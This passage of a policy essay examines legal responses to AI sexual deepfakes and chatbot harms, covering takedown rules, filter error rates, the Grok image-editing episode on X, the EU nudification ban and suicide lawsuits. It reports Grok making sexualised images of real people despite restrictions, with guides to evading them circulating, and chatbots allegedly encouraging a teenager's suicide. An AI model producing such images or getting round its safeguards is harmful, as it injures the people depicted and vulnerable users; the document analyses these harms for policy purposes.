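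The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. The 48 hours start with the request, when much of the harm may already have happened. Suppose the man posts Ruth's picture at 9 a.m. on Monday. Attention to online material tends to peak within 30 hours, in this case by Tuesday afternoon. If a friend alerts Ruth that evening and she sends her request at 9 p.m., the forum has until 9 p.m. on Thursday, 84 hours after the post went up.

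Within the same 48 hours, the platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". This spares Ruth from having to report every repost on that platform, as she would under copyright law. But the Act doesn't define either phrase. A cropped copy is arguably not identical, and a second fake made from the same holiday photograph isn't.

Platforms can find copies of a picture by turning it into a short code, called a hash, and comparing that with the hashes of other pictures. The FTC suggests using hashes to stop removed pictures from reappearing, and sharing the hashes through StopNCII.org so that other platforms can block the pictures too. Neither step is required. Some hashes still match after small changes to a picture, but people can edit it enough to avoid a match.

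A platform that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Ruth can complain to the FTC, but this part of the Act doesn't let her sue the platform, and the penalty wouldn't go to her.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes two legal doubts about the removal duty. The first is whether the duty covers deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act names "digital forgeries" separately from intimate pictures, while the removal part mentions only intimate pictures. A court could infer that Congress left deepfakes out, though the Act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate picture, which suggests they are included. The FTC treats deepfakes as covered. The second doubt is whether a platform could use Section 230 to defeat an FTC lawsuit, since the Act doesn't specify how the two laws fit together.

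The Act's definition of an intimate picture also leaves a gap. It comes from a 2022 law that concerns nudity and sexual acts, so a picture that puts a clothed woman in a bikini would probably not qualify. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that people have used chatbots to make such pictures.

### False requests and the fear of censorship

Copyright law's safeguards against false notices are weak, and the removal part of the Act has fewer.

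| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Statement under penalty of perjury | That the sender acts for the owner | None |
| Penalty for a knowingly false claim | Damages and legal fees | None |
| Time limit for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Uploader's right to object | Counter-notice | None |
| Restoration | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues | No procedure |

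The Act also protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, if the circumstances made it look unlawful. Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that this protection, the short deadline and the large fines encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She fears people will file false removal requests to target transgender people, sex workers who chose to publish their pictures, and political speech.

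The size of this incentive depends on enforcement. Suppose a platform's staff check each request and wrongly refuse one valid request in 500. If the FTC caught every mistake and imposed the full penalty, checking would cost the platform about $106 in expected penalties for each valid request, on top of wages. Removing everything would cost it almost nothing. In practice the FTC will miss most mistakes, and the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", which should leave room for honest errors. A cautious platform may still remove everything rather than risk a penalty.

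President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, which gave critics another reason to worry. The criminal part exempts pictures on matters of public concern, such as evidence of a politician's misconduct, but the removal part has no such exemption. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a picture that was legal to publish.

The best reply to the critics is that the Act is narrow. A valid request has to concern an intimate picture and come from the person in it, so it can't be used to remove an article or an insult. Leaving a fake up by mistake can also do more harm than removing a lawful nude, because a teacher can lose her job over the fake, while a performer may lose some income from the removal.

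A copyright-style counter-notice could let the man who posted Ruth's picture get it restored by lying about her consent, unless she sued him. That is a reason to reject automatic restoration, but it doesn't justify denying the uploader a hearing. A legislature could require the platform to notify the uploader of the removal request, consider any evidence of consent and keep the picture offline in the meantime. It could also penalise knowingly false requests, as copyright law does, without delaying honest ones.

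Courts may have to decide whether the Act violates the right to free speech. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws that punish people for publishing intimate pictures without consent, and the Act's criminal part resembles those laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's main difference from them is the removal duty, so the state rulings are much less useful for predicting whether courts will uphold that duty.

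It will also be hard to tell whether the critics were right about over-removal. Urban and colleagues could measure errors in copyright notices because a public archive held millions of those notices. Nobody could publish a similar archive of intimate pictures, and the Act doesn't even require platforms to report how many requests they receive or refuse. A drafter could require those counts and let an independent auditor examine a confidential sample.

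### The first months of enforcement

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make one.

Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline it had found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the Act. Bluesky's form was harder to use because it required an account, which a bystander may not have, and Snap's because it had no option specifically for deepfakes. Victims who search the web for a form may also see advertisements for paid removal services first. Indicator didn't test whether platforms removed anything. X already had a nudity form in 2024,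 so only repeating the audit could show whether the Act has changed what happens after someone submits one.

On 20 May the FTC warned 12 websites that offer "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC's template letter (2026) made no formal finding that the recipient had broken the law, but asked it to contact the agency within 48 hours about its plan to comply. The removal duty has little effect on the making of pictures, because a nudify site could meet the FTC's complaint by adding a request form and still generate fake nudes of strangers for its customers. Minnesota's law, by contrast, forbids the nudify service itself.

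In September the FTC again asked for complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act by early December 2026. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of cases doesn't show that the FTC is neglecting the law. But platforms still don't know how it will treat a late removal or a missed copy, and how much a $53,088 penalty deters them depends on whether they expect to pay it. Pfefferkorn expects uneven enforcement, with little pressure on companies close to the administration, particularly X.

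Prosecutors have moved faster. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department has announced a first conviction and another case under the criminal part of the Act, and has obtained a warrant to seize two web domains that published sexual deepfakes.

### Three deepfake forums after the Act passed

A law against publishing deepfakes might also discourage people from making and sharing them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for this effect on three websites that host deepfakes. One is 4chan, an anonymous message board. The researchers call the other two Website A and Website B, withholding their names to avoid sending them visitors.

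On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Act, which made it almost certain to become law. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. The researchers treated the two events as one shock.

Traffic to pornography sites rises and falls for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers instead used a synthetic control, a forecast built from things the shock should not have affected, in this case sections of the same websites devoted to other pornography. Suppose that, before the shock, a deepfake section's weekly posts closely tracked 60% of one ordinary section's posts plus 40% of another's. If those sections later receive 1,100 and 600 posts a week, the forecast for the deepfake section is 0.6 × 1,100 + 0.4 × 600 = 900. If it actually receives 1,200, the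 estimated effect is 300 extra posts a week.

The data ran from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. Five of the seven series in the study rose clearly above their forecasts.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
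| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 (not significant) |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 (not significant) |

To see whether chance could explain the rises, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the shock had hit that one. On Website A, the deepfake section departed from its forecast more sharply than any of the 26 comparison sections. The 4chan result is less secure because with only nine comparison sections, the deepfake section had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days just before the House vote. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, and most of the targets were private individuals such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

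Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity around without reducing it. Some of the extra posts must have come from MrDeepfakes users who needed another site, but migration probably doesn't explain the whole increase. MrDeepfakes only ever had 1,880 contributors, while Website A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than forecast in 23 weeks. The Website A figure may count some people twice, and some of the newcomers may have watched MrDeepfakes without posting there.

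The finding that activity didn't fall is more convincing than the claim that the shock caused the increase. AI image tools improved quickly during 2025, which would have increased deepfakes much more than other pornography even if Congress had done nothing. A forecast based on the other sections would miss that growth. Website A's rise also began in mid-March, around the time of a British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that deadline, they found a similar increase of 763 posts a week, but couldn't separate the British law's effect from the American law's.

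The study's data end almost eight months before platforms had to honour removal requests, so they cannot show whether the 48-hour rule works. They cover the period when a new law was expected and the first months of the criminal offence. But the study's notes on the three sites suggest where the rule will work poorly. Website A seems to offer no way to request removal and appears to use hosting linked to Belize. On 4chan, posts disappear within days anyway, often before a request could take effect. Website B generally seems to honour requests, so the rule may help victims there.

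Closing a site doesn't keep its users away from deepfakes for long either. MrDeepfakes opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. Ding and colleagues argue that removing one picture, app or site at a time leaves the rest of the system intact. They identify 11 kinds of technology that support sexual deepfakes, including training data, AI models, app stores, search engines and payment companies. The Act's removal duty applies mainly to one of the 11, the sites and apps where people share the pictures.

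## Requiring prevention and counting its errors

The Take It Down Act can help Ruth only after someone has published a picture of her. A prevention duty makes a company act earlier, and an AI developer can intervene at six main points.

### Where a developer can act

| Point | What the developer does | Harms it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out sexual images, pirated books or other risky material | Close copies of the works left out, and some sexual images | Harms that the model can assemble from harmless material |
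| Model behaviour | Trains the model to refuse certain requests | Dangerous advice, openly sexual requests | Reworded requests |
| Checks on requests | Screens the user's text and uploaded pictures | Requests with an obvious purpose | Requests that look innocent |
| Checks on outputs | Inspects the answer or picture before releasing it | Nudity, famous characters, weapon instructions | Anything that depends on outside facts, such as consent |
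| Limits on use | Restricts a feature to certain users, or closes accounts | Repeated abuse | First offences and new accounts |
| Testing before release | Attacks the system, or compares its results for different groups | Design faults, including unfair treatment of job applicants | Uses that nobody thought to test |

The best point at which to prevent a harm depends on the harm. A model trained without the illustrator's fox is unlikely to reproduce it, so training data matters most for copying. It matters less for Ruth, because a model trained only on beach photographs can still produce a picture of her in a bikini. A chatbot trained without any chemistry couldn't help students with the subject, so its developer has to rely on refusals and checks to prevent dangerous advice.

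A check on outputs suits Ruth's case because it examines the finished picture, whatever the man typed. But a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. The developer can either refuse every realistic nude of a real person, including those adults request of themselves, or ask for proof of consent.

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the system. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan from June to November 2025. It found 156 small add-on files that adapt a downloadable image model to depict a particular person, covering 141 female celebrities. Making such a file can take as few as 20 pictures of the person. A filter on a developer's website doesn't stop people who run the model on their own computers, but they still have to get the files from somewhere. The researchers cite the policy on real people's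 likenesses at Civitai, a large public library of image models, as evidence that hosts can act effectively.

### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's Content ID automates prevention at a very large scale. When an upload matches a file that a copyright owner has supplied, the owner can block the video or take its advertising income. TorrentFreak reports that Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, about 79 a second and 14% more than the year before. It handles roughly 99% of all copyright claims on YouTube.

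Uploaders rarely dispute Content ID copyright claims, but they won most of the disputes they filed in 2025, according to Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of claims, or more than 4 million, and won 2.7 million of those disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed One Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in Six Months* (2024).

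People with a good case are more likely to object, so the results of disputes don't show that most claims are mistaken. But the 2.7 million disputes that uploaders won are probably well below the true number of errors. If 1% of the billion claims made in that half-year were wrong, uploaders had 10 million good cases and won about a quarter of them. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* took similar figures from 2021 as proof that over-blocking is real. That slightly overstates the harm, since many disputed claims diverted advertising income without blocking the video.

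Copyright owners choose to take the income from a video in the overwhelming majority of claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The uploader then loses that income but keeps the audience. An AI developer has no such compromise for a fake nude or a recipe for poison, so it must release the output or refuse.

Most copyright owners can't use Content ID. In late 2022 YouTube offered everyone a web form and gave more than 2.5 million channels a tool that finds reposts. It limited Content ID to just over 9,000 partners that could show a need for it and had the staff to manage it. In 2024 only 4,564 users made claims, averaging nearly half a million each, and the number of eligible owners fell in 2025. YouTube justifies the restriction by saying that a faulty reference file can harm other owners and block lawful videos. The danger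 is real, since one bad file can trigger thousands of wrong claims. But the restriction also leaves an independent musician to search for copies by hand, while record companies can use software to find copies of her competitors' music.

Matching can detect a known song in an upload, but it cannot determine whether the use is a lawful parody. It also cannot detect a new fake of Ruth, because nobody has supplied a reference file. For that, a developer needs a classifier, which analyses what a picture shows instead of comparing it with a list. A classifier can handle new pictures, but its results are less certain than a match.

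### Best efforts under Article 17

The EU turned this kind of filtering into something close to a legal requirement. Under Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, a large video or music-sharing service is liable for infringing uploads unless it has made "best efforts" to prevent them. It must seek licences and keep off its service the specific works that owners have given it enough information to identify. When an owner reports a copy, the service must remove it and try to prevent new uploads of it. American courts refused to impose this last duty on the video site Veoh.

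A service that has operated in the EU for less than three years and has a turnover below €10 million doesn't have to block listed works in advance. But if it attracts more than five million visitors a month, it must try to keep out works it has already removed.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the blocking duties as a threat to free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court accepted that services handling huge numbers of uploads could hardly comply without automatic filters, and that filters restrict expression. It upheld Article 17 because the directive also protects lawful uploads, but it set limits:

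- A filter is unacceptable if it can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material.
- A service doesn't have to block an upload if it would need to make its own independent assessment to know that the upload is unlawful.
- Users need a quick way to complain, with a person reviewing the decision.

In practice this should confine automatic blocking to clear cases. A complete film is easy to block, but a reviewer's three-minute clip should go online, and the owner can then object. The judgment is a useful model for drafters of rules on AI filters, but some AI harms have few clear cases. Whether a medical answer is dangerous may depend on who asked and why, which a filter can't detect.

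### No general monitoring, but a duty to reduce risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, also forbids general monitoring duties. No authority may order a service to check everything its users post or to search actively for illegal activity. The ban protects people from constant surveillance and lawful posts from the errors that checking billions of items would produce.

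The same law requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, and to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. Each platform chooses how to reduce them, for example by redesigning a feature, limiting who can use it or no longer recommending certain posts. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* applied this duty to the way TikTok's recommendations draw users down "rabbit holes", a complaint about the service's design rather than any particular video.

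The two rules are compatible in principle, but a platform may decide that scanning every post is the cheapest way to reduce a risk. The law can't require the platform to do this but allows it to, so a drafter who objects to scanning has to restrict it directly.

A risk duty also depends on the quality of the assessment, which the platform writes itself. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual reports under the DSA assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its network. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. A legislature could avoid this dispute by requiring a new assessment whenever a platform adds a feature that generates content.

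Size thresholds create another gap. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. The search found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women. The other women it linked appeared, for example, on pages that advertised nudify tools beside their names or in leftover search records. The researchers' point about the law is still sound, because most of the harm was on small, often offshore sites that the DSA's strongest duties don't reach.

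### How often a filter is right

Any duty to prevent harm depends on a filter or a person deciding what to block. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Even with error rates this low, the share of blocked requests that are harmless depends heavily on how common harmful requests are.

| Out of 100,000 requests | If 3% are harmful | If 0.1% are harmful |
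|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 3,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 2,850 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 150 | 5 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 1,940 | 1,998 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 59.5% | 4.5% |

The filter has the same error rates in both columns. In the second, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 1,000 to one, so wrongly blocking one harmless request in 50 produces far more wrong blocks than right ones. For half its blocks there to be right, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 1,050.

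The filter can still be worth using. In the second column, it wrongly blocks 21 people for each harmful request it stops. If a fake nude does $5,000 of harm, blocking is worthwhile as long as each mistake does the blocked person less than about $238 of harm. Being unable to edit a holiday photograph does far less harm than that, but wrongly refusing a question about a drug overdose could do much more. The over-removal problem in Grimmelmann and Zhang's model therefore depends on how much wrongly blocked people lose, as well as how often the filter is wrong.

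The result also depends on what a block leads to. Refusing requests may be tolerable when only 4.5% of blocks are correct, but closing accounts or calling the police on the same evidence would punish 21 innocent people for every guilty one. Repeated blocks are better evidence. If errors were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 innocent users would have three or more of their ten requests blocked. But errors cluster, because someone who sells swimwear will trigger the filter repeatedly. A person should therefore review the account before the company closes it.

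Having people review every block is expensive. A service that receives a million requests a day, 0.1% of them harmful, would block about 20,900 requests a day. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 349 hours, or 44 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only appeals is much cheaper, but if 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal, 95% of the mistakes stand. The company would save money by making appeals harder, so a rule should also require it to check a random sample of uncontested blocks.

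The service could also use a second automatic filter to recheck only the requests that the first had blocked. If both filters had the same error rates, the service would block 90 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones out of 100,000, so 69% of its blocks would be correct. It would miss ten harmful requests instead of five. The improvement would be smaller if both filters made errors on the same pictures, which is likely when they were trained on similar examples.

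Small firms have particular trouble measuring how well their filters work. To estimate the share of harmful requests that a filter catches to within about 2.5 percentage points, a firm needs roughly 300 harmful examples. If it receives 10,000 requests a day and 0.1% are harmful, collecting that many takes a month, and someone would have to examine all 300,000 requests to find the ones the filter missed. Large developers can spread this work over far more users. A regulator could help by providing a common test set, or by letting small deployers rely on filters that the model's developer has tested. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake for sexual deepfakes, since a nudify site can do a lot of damage with very few staff.

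### Grok on X

In December 2025 xAI let people edit images with Grok on X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask the chatbot to change her clothes, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. The New York Times estimated the total at 1.8 million images or more, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated it in the millions. Vergnolle, relying on the same group, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The counts use different definitions and partly cover the same images, so they can't be added together, but they all show that the scale was very large.

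xAI seems to have had few people working on prevention. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle indicate that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

X first blamed users, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. On 9 January it limited image generation and editing through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

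These restrictions didn't stop the abuse. Reuters found that Grok still sexualised people when users told it those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, including some of an American politician. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to evading the restrictions were publicly available. In a stock-market filing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

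Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires services like X both to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal intimate images and to remove those images quickly. Ofcom welcomed the January restrictions but continued its investigation (CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*). It then planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*).

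According to the latest update in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October the regulator dropped its questions about children's access to pornography, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional finding and promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

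The British law also has a large gap. According to dig.watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images because the Act didn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one conversation. Whether the company had a duty to prevent an image therefore depended on which of its services the user opened, even though the same model could make the image in either.

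The European Commission opened its own investigation under the DSA early in 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December. Both regulators have now spent most of a year investigating. Careful procedure takes time and protects companies from arbitrary fines, but prevention depends on the company expecting a penalty, and so far X has had little reason to expect a quick one.

### When making and publishing are one act

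Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) provide the fullest measurement of what happened after the January restrictions in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. X refused their request for data under the DSA's rules on research access. They then used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations, including 50,041 with a Grok-made image that they could still retrieve.

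An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as cases where Grok had supplied sexualised images of real people at a user's request. A researcher checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full set. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

The researchers' own detector performed very close to the invented filter at a harm rate of 3%. Its flags were correct 58% of the time, and it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the conversations that weren't abusive. A developer that blocked everything it flagged would have refused more than 1,100 acceptable images to stop about 1,500 abusive ones.

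The true share may be higher than 3%. The researchers checked 100 conversations that the model did not flag, and the model's published accuracy implies that it missed one. A single miss is weak evidence, but the same rate across all 47,398 unflagged conversations would add about 470 cases and bring the share to 4%. But only one person confirmed the flagged cases, and annotators in the earlier check sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate.

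The study can't show how well X's restrictions worked, because it has no data from before January. Its percentage is much lower than the roughly 41% of images that the New York Times review found to be sexualised, but the two figures aren't comparable. The newspaper counted sexualised imagery of women, while Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests to sexualise a real person. The study's sample also leaves out private conversations with Grok and posts that were already deleted.

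The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and nine of those people accounted for a fifth of the total. Closing their accounts might have prevented around 300 images without wrongly refusing anyone else's request. Some of the nine would have opened new accounts, although having to pay for another subscription would have made that more of a nuisance.

Older tools left time for someone to intervene before a picture became public. A man had to find a nudify tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, he can do all of this with one public reply. The woman may notice the picture sooner than Ruth would, because it appears under her own post, but by then other people can see it too. A platform also can't catch a new picture by matching it against a list of known ones. Even if the platform removed the picture in an hour, well within the 48-hour deadline,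 it would be up for that hour, whereas a check on the output could stop it from appearing at all.

That check would have to cover more than the words of the request. Many users in the study asked for small changes, such as a more transparent dress or two open buttons. Others supplied a picture of a woman and another of a costume, and asked Grok to combine them. Any of these requests might be innocent in a fashion shoot. To detect the abuse, the system needs to compare the original photograph with the result and take earlier edits into account.

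### The EU's ban on nudification

The EU now imposes a duty on developers themselves. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which explain the legislators' reasons, list possible safeguards for most of the six points, from cleaning the training data to restricting use. A tool made for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect proof of consent from the person shown.

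Like Minnesota's law, the ban applies to the tool itself, so it doesn't depend on Ruth finding the picture. But it covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity, not partly nude ones. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, only 42% of the abusive conversations involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and even that category includes unbuttoning a shirt. More than half of the conversations would probably remain legal under this ban.

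### Speech and cost

A filter can suppress lawful expression before anyone sees it, leaving the user with no removed file to contest. According to the recitals, the ban is nonetheless a justified restriction because it applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows depictions made with consent, and requires no more than reasonable measures from general-purpose developers.

That is the legislators' assessment of their own law, and no court has tested it. But the narrow definition answers part of the objection. Donald Trump was among the most frequent targets in the Grok study, and one user wanted him in a gothic bunny costume. A ban covering such pictures would catch political satire as well as abuse of private women. The EU left partly nude pictures out of its ban, which protects satire but also leaves out pictures of private women in bikinis. A drafter could instead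 extend the ban to sexualised pictures of private individuals and exempt satire of public figures, but a filter would then have to identify public figures. The AI model in the Grok study identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

Checking requests also raises a privacy concern, because it means reading them. An automatic check adds little intrusion by itself, since the developer's system already processes every request to answer it, but keeping the requests or passing them to the police adds a lot. A prevention duty could require the check while limiting how long the developer may store what the check finds.

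The cost objection is strongest for small, lawful firms. The EU ban requires safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system, which should allow a small developer to do less than Google. But a firm won't know in advance what a regulator will consider reasonable. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, guidance from the law firm Paul Weiss, advises developers of image, video and audio models to prioritize filtering training data and using classifiers on requests and outputs. A published list of measures that regulators accept would be more useful to a start-up than legal advice.

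Critics can also argue that honest companies will pay for filters while the worst sites ignore the law. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. The ban was a day old, so this shows only that the sites hadn't left voluntarily. They still need customers and a way to take payment. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their services. Shultz and colleagues would go further and give duties to app stores, payment companies and web hosts, because those businesses can cut off an offshore site that ignores a fine.

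## Product liability and the incentive to prevent harm

Under product liability, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker without depending on a regulator like Ofcom. As with other kinds of liability after harm, they have to notice the harm, trace it to its source and prove their case.

Noticing the harm can be the hardest part with chatbots, because it often develops in private conversations. One mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that she learned of the abuse of her son in time to follow an ambulance to a mental health hospital, but that other parents never had the chance to save their child.

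### When a chatbot is defective

American courts can hold a maker liable for three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if the design makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. The third kind is failure to warn, where the maker left out a warning or instruction that would have made the product reasonably safe.

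Suppose a companion chatbot, which plays a character for its user to talk to, encourages a depressed 15-year-old to kill himself. His parents would have a good claim for a manufacturing defect if an engineer had accidentally switched off the self-harm filter on one server. If every user had the same model and filter, the parents would normally have to argue that the design was defective.

A claim for failure to warn is easier to explain to a jury, since a notice costs almost nothing. But the parents must show that a warning would have changed what happened. A notice that the characters are fictional may do little for a boy who already knows he is talking to a machine, though a warning to his parents might have done more.

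Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. The parents might propose a chatbot that drops its character and offers a crisis line whenever a conversation turns to suicide. If this cost $3 million a year to run and interrupted 200,000 harmless conversations a year, at a loss of $5 each, the total annual cost would be $4 million. The existing design would be defective if the change prevented one death a year and the court valued a life at $10 million. If the change prevented only one death every five years, the benefit would be $2 million a year and the developer would win.

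Jurors rarely do the calculation so explicitly, but the parties still argue over the quantities in it. The most important quantity here is the number of deaths that a safeguard would prevent, and the developer has the chat logs that would help to estimate it.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test suits the parents better, because few people expect an entertainment app to encourage a child's suicide, and the parents can argue this without chat logs. But as stories about harmful chatbots spread, people expect less of them, so a developer could benefit from its industry's bad reputation. Engineers also learn little from the test about which safeguards would be enough.

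California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, lets claimants use either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectation test. Under its version of the risk-utility test, from *Barker v. Lull* (1978), the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This moves much of the burden of proof to the company, which holds the records. California's courts reserve the consumer-expectation test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, and the parties could argue at length over whether a chatbot is one of them.

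### The American cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge was also not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

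The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user is part of its design, but it harms people only through what the chatbot writes. The court also assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage.

No jury tested them. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle to settle several such cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). A settlement can compensate a family sooner and spare it a trial, but it leaves other developers without a court decision on which safeguards the law requires.

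The lawsuits may have led Character.AI to change its product while they were still pending. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Liability is meant to produce precautions like this one. But the announcement came a year after Garcia sued, when lawmakers were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

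OpenAI now faces many more claims. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending suits in June, when Florida became the first state to sue the company. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing technology companies, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two say the chatbot drove them into psychosis.

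According to his family's lawyers, Habib had no history of mental illness, and the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, it helps exclude other explanations, often the hardest part of proving that words caused a suicide. It also means his parents had little reason to check his conversations while he was alive.

In an earlier case, *Raine*, OpenAI argued that a teenager who died had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Misuse is a weaker defence if the developer could foresee it, and a developer can easily foresee that some teenagers will talk to a chatbot about suicide.

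Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, and also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state doesn't have to wait for a family to discover a harm and hire a lawyer, and it can usually prove that a company misled consumers without proving that the product caused a particular death. These suits therefore avoid two of the main obstacles families face. However, the same claims are now before nine state courts, which could reach different conclusions.

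California has grouped many of the private suits into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This should make the claims cheaper to prove, since families can share experts and internal documents.

### A duty to stop a user's crime

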